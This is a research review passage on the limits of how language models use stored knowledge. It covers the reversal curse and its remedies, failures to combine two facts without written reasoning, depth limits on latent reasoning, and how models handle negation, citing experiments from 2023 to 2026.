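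The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always preferred names it had been trained to produce at the end of sentences, whatever the description. The test therefore shows a strong bias toward those names as well as a missing link from description to name.

Fine-tuning did better on one dataset, in which the facts formed a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, and the model reversed some facts at above-chance rates. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped it do this. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may connect eagles with birds because eagles have wings, without reversing the first sentence.

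They also used the model's skill at using facts in a prompt to improve its training data. A model read the training sentences, wrote rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and was then trained on these as well. On the celebrity data, this raised accuracy on reversed questions to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. The method works because the new training text contains the reversed facts, so it does not show that the model became better at reversing facts it had learned in only one direction.

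### Wikipedia facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the band comes first in the source text, the direct question is "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and the reverse question is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

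They first checked whether the model had stored each fact. The model read the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and then, without thinking, either completed the passage or answered a question about it. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either prompt were correct. In the title's metaphor, a fact the model hasn't stored is an "empty shelf", and a stored fact it can't retrieve is a "lost key".

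GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

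Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two entities in both directions and have trouble only with retrieval. In support of this, thinking helped reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Parameter scale helped more with storage. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 models had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. But a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the models had stored and could not recall.

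None of this refutes the experiments on invented facts, because the models' training data may have included the Wikipedia facts in both orders, whereas the invented facts tested appeared in only one.

The multiple-choice result is also weaker evidence of two-way storage than it looks, because the prompt contains the right answer. A model that sees Oasis among the options can recall the Boardwalk from Oasis, the direction it learned, and check the result against the question. It could pass without having stored the reverse direction. Lampinen and colleagues prevented this by keeping the four names out of the prompt, and their fine-tuned model failed.

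Thinking may help in a similar way if the model writes down candidate answers and checks each one in the forward direction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning can help a model recall even single-step facts that it otherwise almost never produces. But when the reasoning contains hallucinated facts, the final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best recalls their stored knowledge, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

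### Remedies and what they change

Researchers have tried to remove the curse by changing the training text, the prediction task or the network. Only some of these remedies train the model to predict A from B for the fact in question.

| Remedy | What it changes | Practice at predicting A from B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | Training text | Yes |
| Masked or diffusion training | Prediction task | Yes |
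| Identity bridge | Training text | Only indirectly |
| JEPA-based model | Prediction task and network | Only for other facts |

The most direct approach is to train on reversed text as well. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on every passage twice, once forward and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The reversed copy of "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" is "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington", so ordinary next-token prediction also trains the model to go from the film to the director. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

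Masked training hides parts of a sentence and has the model predict them from the words on both sides, so hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found early evidence that this helps with reversal. GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama, which was trained from left to right, scored 0%.

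Filling in the first blank of a sentence does not obviously prepare a model for a question in which B comes first. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied the transfer in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several rounds. In a one-layer model, the support that B at position j gives to A at a blank in position i is

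α(i, j) × Y(A, B).

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of position. The attention weight α(i, j) determines how much Y(A, B) affects the prediction at the blank. Training on "[blank] is B" increases Y(A, B), which can also help the model predict A in "B is [blank]" if it still attends to B.

In their tests, one-layer diffusion models trained on one order answered 34% to 56% of the reversed questions, compared with 0% for a left-to-right model. Accuracy on reversed questions also depended on how the network represents word positions, and was above 99% with one method and below 30% with another. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, training on forward facts steadily raised the probability of the right answer to reversed questions, but that probability stayed below the one for forward questions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found the curse in large diffusion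 models and traced it partly to masking that hides only part of a name and to training data that state relations in only one direction.

### Two entries for one fact

Even where masked training works, the model does not seem to learn each fact as one unit that it can recall in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared a masked model with a next-token model trained to restore hidden words. The models saw many facts in both orders during training, and were then tested on reversing facts they had seen in only one. The last column shows the results when A, the first entity in the sentence, was never hidden.

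| Invented data | Masked model | Next-token model with masking | Either model, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models therefore needed training on predicting A itself, and seeing the words on both sides was not enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations for each fact and its reverse. If a model had one shared entry for both, the activations should be close together, but they were far apart. A simple classifier also failed to find a consistent transformation from a fact to its reverse. Both results suggest that the models store two separate entries, although the classifier would have missed a nonlinear link.

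This agrees with the theory of Jeon and colleagues. Their one-layer model uses the weight Y(A, B) to predict A given B, wherever the blank is, and a different weight, Y(B, A), to predict B given A. Masked training improves both weights because it trains the model on both predictions.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues tried to get models to reverse facts without training on the reversed versions. They added statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" to training data such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". The additions give no new information about who is married to whom. In their theory of a one-layer model, gradient descent tends toward the simplest table of weights that fits the training data, and the added statements make that table include a link from Bob to Alice.

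They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 random pairs of names, and accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. But when they used the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse. It also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Because "Alice's husband" refers to Bob, the successful version nearly states the reversed fact, so it is closer to training on reversed facts than it first appears.

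Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number to 10% when names had three tokens.

### Binding names to concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to a failure of binding, meaning that the model doesn't connect everything it learns about a person to one internal concept. This would explain why names matter. The model may represent Tom Smith one way when it reads his name and another way when it predicts his name, so knowledge attached to one representation does not reach the other.

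To test this, they first replaced each person's name with a single symbol. They trained ordinary transformers on some facts in both directions and on others in only one. On the missing reversed questions, the models ranked the right answer at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. When each person instead had a two-token name whose parts other people shared, accuracy was 0.0%. Left-to-right transformers can therefore learn to reverse facts, but in these experiments they did so only when they did not have to recognize and produce names.

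Wang and Sun also argue that similar names interfere with each other during learning. Let a and b be the internal vectors for two people, and let α and β be the activations that their names produce in the layer below. A training step of size η on a loss L changes the first vector by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is what the model should learn about the first person. The second comes from the other person and is zero if the two people's activations do not overlap. If Tom Smith and Tom Stone produce overlapping activations, learning about one also shifts the representation of the other.

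Their remedy uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, so the model uses the same representation for a person in both roles. The model could then reverse facts it had seen in one direction, but accuracy fell as the network got deeper and more people shared each part of a name. Widening the network helped only a little. Replacing part of it with a memory layer, which keeps entries for different names separate, helped much more with nearly the same number of parameters.

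These results support the binding account in small, artificial settings. The design depends on knowing in advance where each concept appears in the sentence and that each name refers to one concept. Wang and Sun say it is far from a general solution.

### What has shrunk and what persists

On natural facts, thinking narrows GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. This is the clearest improvement because the model and the facts stayed the same. The change since GPT-4 is harder to measure, because GPT-4's 33% on celebrity parents and GPT-5's 74% on Wikipedia facts come from different questions with different scoring. Larger training sets probably help by including more facts in both orders, but Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of tokens cannot cover everything, because a few facts are very common and most are rare.

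The failure persists for newly learned facts under standard next-token training. Accuracy on reversed questions was near zero for GPT-3 in 2023, Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2025, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models in 2026. None of these was a leading model in 2026, so the tests do not rule out improvement in the leading models. A similar problem affects facts that researchers edit directly into a model's weights. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), even a diffusion model may not retrieve an edited fact when asked the reversed question. For now, anyone adding facts to a model should write them in both orders or supply them in the prompt.

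## Combining two facts without written steps

Unlike a reversed question, a two-step question, such as the earlier one about Mount Fuji and the yen, requires two facts. For example, when a question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the linking entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Models that know both facts often fail when they have to answer immediately, and the evidence is mixed on whether larger models fail less often.

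### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong although it answers both component questions correctly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine up to four facts. The model answered the full question and both components correctly for 609 of the two-step questions, and got only the full question wrong for 420. It got the full question and at least one component wrong for another 301, which count toward the ordinary error rate but not the gap.

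The gap leaves out those 301 questions, because missing knowledge could explain the failure. It is 420/(609 + 420), or 41%, whereas counting every error would give 54%. The same calculation on the other counts gives these gaps:

| Facts combined | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 41% |
| 3 | 73% | 59% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% |

Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 and applied it to GPT-3 models of increasing size. The larger models answered more single-fact and two-step questions correctly, but the gap stayed near 40%. It narrowed when the model wrote out its steps, either as an ordinary chain of thought or by writing and answering its own follow-up questions.

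### Shortcuts on natural facts

On natural facts, a model may have learned to associate "Imagine" with Yoko Ono directly, or it may guess an answer that is common for that kind of question. These shortcuts can inflate scores. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes tests in which removing direct shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

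Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for shortcuts by deleting part of each question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model. This filters out the easiest guesses, but a model may still have memorized an answer that it gives only to the full question.

The SOCRATES dataset, released in 2024, is stricter because it also excludes questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. One kind of question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a particular actor was born, so the linking entity is a year. The best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the linking entity was a country, but about 5% when it was a year (compositionality gaps of about 20% and 95%). Increasing model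 size helped unevenly.

Calling the gap on natural facts simply flat would therefore be wrong, because an average can combine one kind of question that models almost always get right with another that they almost always get wrong. At the SOCRATES rates, a test with three country questions for every year question would show a gap of 39%, close to the figure for GPT-3. The average could also stay the same from one model to the next while the gap closed for some linking entities.

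Recent models can combine facts even when the linking entity is a number. *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few web pages are likely to connect Tesla with radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, which was better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer releases are not always better at latent composition.

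Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, compared leading models' answers with and without written steps on the questions from Biran and colleagues. The difference may be shrinking as models grow, but they caution that this may be because larger models have memorized more of the answers.

### Invented facts learned separately

To rule out memorization, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-step question is where Russ's spouse was born. The dataset had 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-step question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the individual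 facts, each in 30 phrasings.

On those 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in writing. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B assigned about the same probability to the right answers as to answers shuffled among the questions.

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of composition, because the model can learn a direct association between Russ and Showing when they appear together.

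Models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of them was born in the same year as each of three others, and asked when one of those others was born. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. Llama 3 8B is the same size, so its different results must come from something other than size, such as the training text or the form of the questions.

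The clearest success came when only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favorite language, which required the model's existing knowledge that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such datasets, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions, or about three in ten of those for which it could recall both facts. No training text could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so the model must have combined the two facts.

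### Practice with combined facts

Models may need training on facts used in combination before they can combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend and an enemy as well as a birthday, an employer and other attributes. The training text stated single facts about everyone, but it included two-step statements, such as when someone's friend was born, for only one group of people.

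After fine-tuning on some of the first group, the best version of a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about others in that group. It correctly answered about 1% of two-step questions about people outside the group, although it got 82% of the single-fact questions about them right. A second, Llama-style model gave similar results.

The 76% may overstate the model's ability to combine facts. Two-step statements helped only when at least some of them left out the friend's name; when all of them named the friend, accuracy stayed at 2%. A model can learn the answer as a single association from a statement that gives the friend's birthday without naming the friend, so it doesn't need a second lookup. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1% even in the group with two-step training text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular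 people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

Karmim and colleagues also compared models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters on the people without two-step training text, and all three scored 1%. They argue that more parameters could not make up for the missing text. However, even the largest of these models has less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Llama 3 8B could also answer some two-step questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, although no text had combined facts about her. So a model does not always need to see two-step text about the person in the question.

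### Finding the linking entity in time

In a single forward pass, a model can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers after the one that identifies him. Biran and colleagues tested this account by copying the model's internal vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever the vector represents. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the vector contained information about him.

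The test covered six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the linking entity was first readable at layer 8 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 17. This order fits the account, though the method found the linking entity in only about half of the correct cases.

If a model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. In four of the six models, the linking entity became readable at a later layer, on average, when the model failed. For Llama 3 8B, the average was layer 11.9 in failures and 8.9 in successes. In the other two models, it became readable slightly earlier in failures, so late identification cannot be the only cause of failure.

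To give the models another chance to use the result, Biran and colleagues then copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the computation continue from there, a method they call back-patching. This produced the right answer in up to 66% of previously failed cases. They counted a case as fixed if any choice of the two layers worked, so a fixed rule for choosing the layers would probably fix fewer. Still, this shows that in many of the failed cases the model contained the necessary facts and could use them from a different starting layer.

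Layer order does not explain the failures on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that if each fact were stored at a random depth, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance. A model whose only problem was the order should answer about half of the two-step questions. They also forced the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but Llama 3 8B still failed.

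### Why the second fact matters more

A model may be able to use a stored fact in one step of a two-step combination but not in the other. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on random facts about 2,000 invented entities and on many two-step combinations of those facts. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of the training examples but got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on new combinations approached 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

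The experiment also included some facts that appeared in training only individually, not in two-step examples. The model never learned to combine those facts with each other, even after 2 million training steps. Larger models learned the training distribution in fewer steps but failed in the same way.

Wang and colleagues traced the cause to how the layers split the task. The first five layers found the linking entity, and the layers above them looked up the second fact. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact, but storing that copy reduces the training loss only if the fact serves as a second step in some training example.

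More data of the same kind did not help, but a higher proportion of two-step examples did. With 18 two-step examples for each individual fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished learning the training set.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but separated the roles of the two facts. The training data included every fact on its own and some of the facts in two-step examples as well.

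| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Model succeeds |
| No | Yes | Model improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Model fails |
| No | No | Model fails |

Success therefore depended on practice with the second fact. When the model learns a fact on its own, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only turn that answer into an output word. This doesn't train the upper layers to look up a fact about a linking entity. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training the upper layers to do such lookups directly on the single facts. The model then improved greatly on the pairings it had failed.

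This could explain why Balesni and colleagues got such different results. Facts about real programming languages had probably served as the second step in much ordinary text, while the invented facts about Hay had not. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, the people without two-step training text correspond to the last row of the table, because their friends and enemies also came from that group. If this explanation is right, a model should do much worse when the natural fact comes first and the invented fact second. The 17 datasets did not test this, because they always put the invented fact first.

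Zhang and colleagues also tried a looped model, which passes its vectors through the same group of layers twice. A fact stored in those layers is then available for both lookups, so the upper layers don't need a separate copy. The looped model succeeded on all four pairings. Writing a chain of thought has a similar effect, because the linking entity, once written, is processed again from the first layer. A looped model doesn't need to write this intermediate text, but it has to be trained with the loop, whereas back-patching works on an existing model.

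### Answers that appear before the linking entity

The layer-by-layer account is based mostly on two-step questions and artificial data. Liu and colleagues tested it on longer questions, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-J-6B. In four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the question by layer 4.2 on average, while the first linking entity became readable at its expected position at layer 5.6. If the model had worked through the facts in order, the answer should have become readable last.

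Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and that attention in later layers selects the answer. In this view, a model that has stored every fact it needs can still fail, because the question did not trigger recall of the right ones or because attention selected the wrong one.

Two-step questions did not show this reversal, so the finding does not contradict Biran and colleagues' results on the questions they studied. Researchers can also read an entity out of a vector even when the model never uses that information. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by disrupting vectors at different layers and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. They found that early recall influenced the answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer questions. But an early bias toward a common answer could have the same effect, so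 some of these correct answers may come from shortcuts.

### How many steps fit into one pass

Questions about facts are a poor way to find the maximum number of latent steps, because longer questions bring in more facts and more possible shortcuts. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses path-finding puzzles instead. Several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model gets a list of the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point after the start on that branch. If the branch runs from the start through D and E to F, the model has to trace F back to E and E back to D, which is the answer. All the branches look alike near the start, so local clues don't help.

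Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single branch length, with feedback only on whether its final answer was right. They counted a model as capable at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. This standard is lenient, so the figures below are not lengths the models handled reliably.

| Model | How it learned the task | Most latent steps |
|---|---|---|
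| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer, yet it managed only two more steps. Adding layers to the small transformer did not get it past three steps. Size helped more with the number of branches. The small transformer failed with ten, while the fine-tuned language models handled ten easily. GPT-5.4 may be capable of more than the seven steps it managed, because outsiders cannot fine-tune it, and fine-tuning worked at least as well as examples in the prompt for the other language models.

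When Xu and colleagues let models write out the path, the models solved puzzles with twenty steps, the most attempted, after only 20 training updates. Part of that advantage came from training examples that showed them how to trace the path backward in writing, whereas the models without written steps had to discover a method from final answers alone.

The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles with up to eight steps by repeating the same operation, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat random guessing. A model that starts with eight-step puzzles gets no credit for tracing only the first few steps, so it has little to learn from.

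Curriculum training, which mixes short problems with long ones, supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained this way were nearly perfect at 15 or more latent steps, so seven steps is not a hard limit of the architecture. The ordinary text that language models learn from also mixes short and long problems, so experiments that train on only one length may underestimate how many latent steps the models can learn from it. But Pan and colleagues report that the amount of data needed to learn latent reasoning grows exponentially with the number of steps, though a curriculum greatly reduces that amount.

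Model size had a stronger effect in experiments on a simpler kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models that had to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent the word that follows, "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", the mid-sized ones improved gradually, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of cases that required it. Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made the models less likely to choose "an", so the plan influenced the choice.

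After reading that four of five dogs had left, some smaller models could work out that one remained but did not use that number in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". Planning further ahead was difficult for models of every size. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger models could finish a rhyming couplet more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

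These results fit with *The Depth Ceiling*, because choosing "an" requires looking only one step ahead. Larger models become much better at using one intermediate result they have not written down, but a long chain requires them to pass many such results from one layer to the next. In the path-finding puzzles, training on a varied set of lengths extended that chain far more than adding parameters did.

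## Negation and quantifiers in language models

To complete "A robin is not a", a model has to combine the fact that a robin is a bird with the word "not" and choose a different noun. In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Allyson Ettinger found that Google's BERT preferred "bird" to an unrelated noun whether or not the sentence contained "not". Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found the same insensitivity that year using a larger set of facts.

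As language models grew larger, they often got worse at negation before they got better. Models released in 2026 still answer some negated questions incorrectly, though flaws in the tests explain some of these errors. Performance on quantifiers such as "few" has a similar history, including a dispute over how to measure the failures.

### Larger models that overlook "not"

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". They measured the error rate as the share of probability in each model's top guesses that went to words like "medicine", which would be right without the "not". In the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model had the lowest error rate. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had an error rate of 8%, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had one of 17%.

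But a model that hasn't learned what an expectorant is can avoid "medicine" by accident. The measure also penalizes only a fixed list of words, so a model can score well by completing the sentence with nonsense. The rising error rate may therefore mean only that larger models recall more facts but still fail to account for the "not".

Truong and colleagues also asked models whether one sentence follows from another when negation affects the answer. Size made almost no difference within the GPT-Neo family. The table shows accuracy for two larger models and for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

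| Test | Chance | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" added to ordinary sentences (SNLI-neg) | 33% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% |
| "Not" added to more varied texts (MNLI-neg) | 33% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% |
| "Not" applies to part of a sentence, as in "not all people" | 33% | 29.8% | 46.9% | 64.7% |
| "Not" reverses an inference | 50% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% |

The last test uses the fact that anyone who owns a dog owns a mammal, but someone who doesn't own a dog may still own a mammal. InstructGPT probably applied the rule for positive sentences to negative ones. Its accuracy fell to 40% when the prompt included a statement that the question required reasoning about negation.

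Truong and colleagues conclude that instruction training matters much more than size. InstructGPT's scores support this, but OpenAI has not published the model's training data, which may have included similar exercises. In a small trial, the newer ChatGPT did well on difficult items from these tests, so Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to later models.

### The negated questions of the Inverse Scaling Prize

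Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize developed their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organizers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out any that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. All the winners received third prizes because no task met the criteria for the larger prizes, which were worth up to $100,000.

One Inverse Scaling Prize winner, NeQA, consists of 300 multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted after "is". An invented example is "A hammer is not a kind of", with the options "tool" and "fruit". Human checkers agreed with 98% of the answers. Such checks mattered because swapping the right and wrong labels in an easy test would also produce inverse scaling, as *Inverse Scaling* points out. For a model that ignores "not", NeQA is equivalent to a test with swapped labels, so the model's score falls as it gets better at answering the original questions.

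NeQA was one of the six prize tasks that became U-shaped when Wei and colleagues added PaLM, though the best score stayed near chance.

### Learning the facts before learning "not"

In *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), Yuhui Zhang, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues explained the U-shape by separating the ability to answer the original NeQA question from the ability to apply the "not". Question answering improved steadily with model size, while handling of negation stayed poor until models reached a certain size and then improved quickly.

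With two options per question, simple arithmetic shows how these abilities combine. Let *a* be the probability that a model picks the right option when there is no "not", and *n* the probability that it acts on a "not". If the two are independent, the model answers a negated question correctly when it succeeds at both steps or fails at both, so its accuracy is

an + (1 − a)(1 − n) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(n − ½).

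The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Knows the answer (a) | Acts on "not" (n) | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Small | 70% | 10% | 34% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 60% | 59% |
| Very large | 97% | 95% | 92% |

Any gain in knowledge lowers the score as long as *n* is below one half. Testing only the first three models would therefore suggest inverse scaling, while testing only the last three would suggest steady improvement. *Beyond Positive Scaling* found falling, U-shaped and rising curves on the same task, depending on the model family and the prompt.

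This is a more specific version of the distractor explanation, in which the original question is the distractor task. It is easier to test because researchers can score that question separately. Wei and colleagues caution that the test would be imperfect because the two abilities may also affect each other.

### The same question with and without "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave recent models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer to the second. They built 105,048 pairs from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, negating the questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The last column of the table covers only cases in which the model answered the original question correctly.

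| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |

The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. When they changed it, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

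Size clearly seems to help within the Gemma 3 family, but the two closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did no better than the largest Gemma. The comparison between sizes is also imperfect. Each model was tested only on the negated versions of questions it had answered correctly, so the larger models had a different and probably harder set.

Some repeated answers may not be failures. Someone who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" may assume that the "not" is a mistake and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues used a model to screen the questions for grammar and clear meaning, but told it not to reject unnatural ones. One question that passed was "What is by no means the color of the clean shirt?" They did not test how people answer such questions. They also do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering.

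Taking the negation for a typing error probably doesn't explain all the repeated answers. Each model tended to favor certain answers to negated questions. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when the original answer was not its favorite, but in only 34% when it was. A suspected typing error would be no reason to repeat one particular city more often than others.

### Suppressing an answer instead of excluding it

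To find out how models arrive at a new answer, Yoon and colleagues traced the computation in four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They found three changes when a question contains "not":

- Some attention heads, the units that bring in information from other tokens, draw less on "Spain". This weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
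- Certain neurons favor particular cities, such as Paris, largely regardless of which city the question excludes.

Research on people suggests that they process negation by first retrieving the meaning without it, then using that meaning to work out what to exclude. The models instead make the original answer less likely and a default answer more likely, without reliably checking one against the other. If the default is Paris, this works when the prompt asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but it makes it harder to name one that is not the capital of France.

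The mechanism was also active when the model failed, but it was weaker. In Gemma 3 12B, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the answer changed, and from 38% to 17% when the model repeated itself. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the mechanism where the model had repeated its answer. Doubling the changes in 256 neurons cut repetition from 100% to 59%. Removing what five attention heads drew from the words that identify the answer cut it only to 95%, so the neurons seem to matter more.

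Greater confidence in a fact could make a model more likely to fail when that fact is negated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Madrid" has a raw score of 12, the next city has 9, and "not" lowers Madrid's score by 4. The other city now scores higher, 9 to 8. If Madrid had started at 15, it would still score higher, 11 to 9.

Models repeated answers more often when they were more confident in them, though the strength of this pattern varied. The cause is less certain. If stronger retrieval of the original answer caused the failures, the attention paths that retrieve it should give it more support when models fail. Yoon and colleagues did not find this in any of the four models.

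They nevertheless used the idea to design a training method. If *z* stands for the model's scores on the original question and *z*′ for its scores on the negated one, the training target is

z + β(z′ − z),

where β is at least 1. They pick the smallest β that makes another answer lead by as much as the original answer did before. In the example, Madrid's 3-point lead requires a β of 1.5, which gives Madrid 6 and the other city 9. A 6-point lead requires a β of 3.

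After this training on factual questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 97% of the time on new questions of the same kind, up from 58%. On the other five benchmarks, the rate rose from 47% to 85%, and general ability hardly changed. So a model of this size can learn to respond to "not". Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers gave similar rates, but the model relied on a few stock answers. When the excluded answer was the one it gave most often, it changed its answer less often than before fine-tuning.

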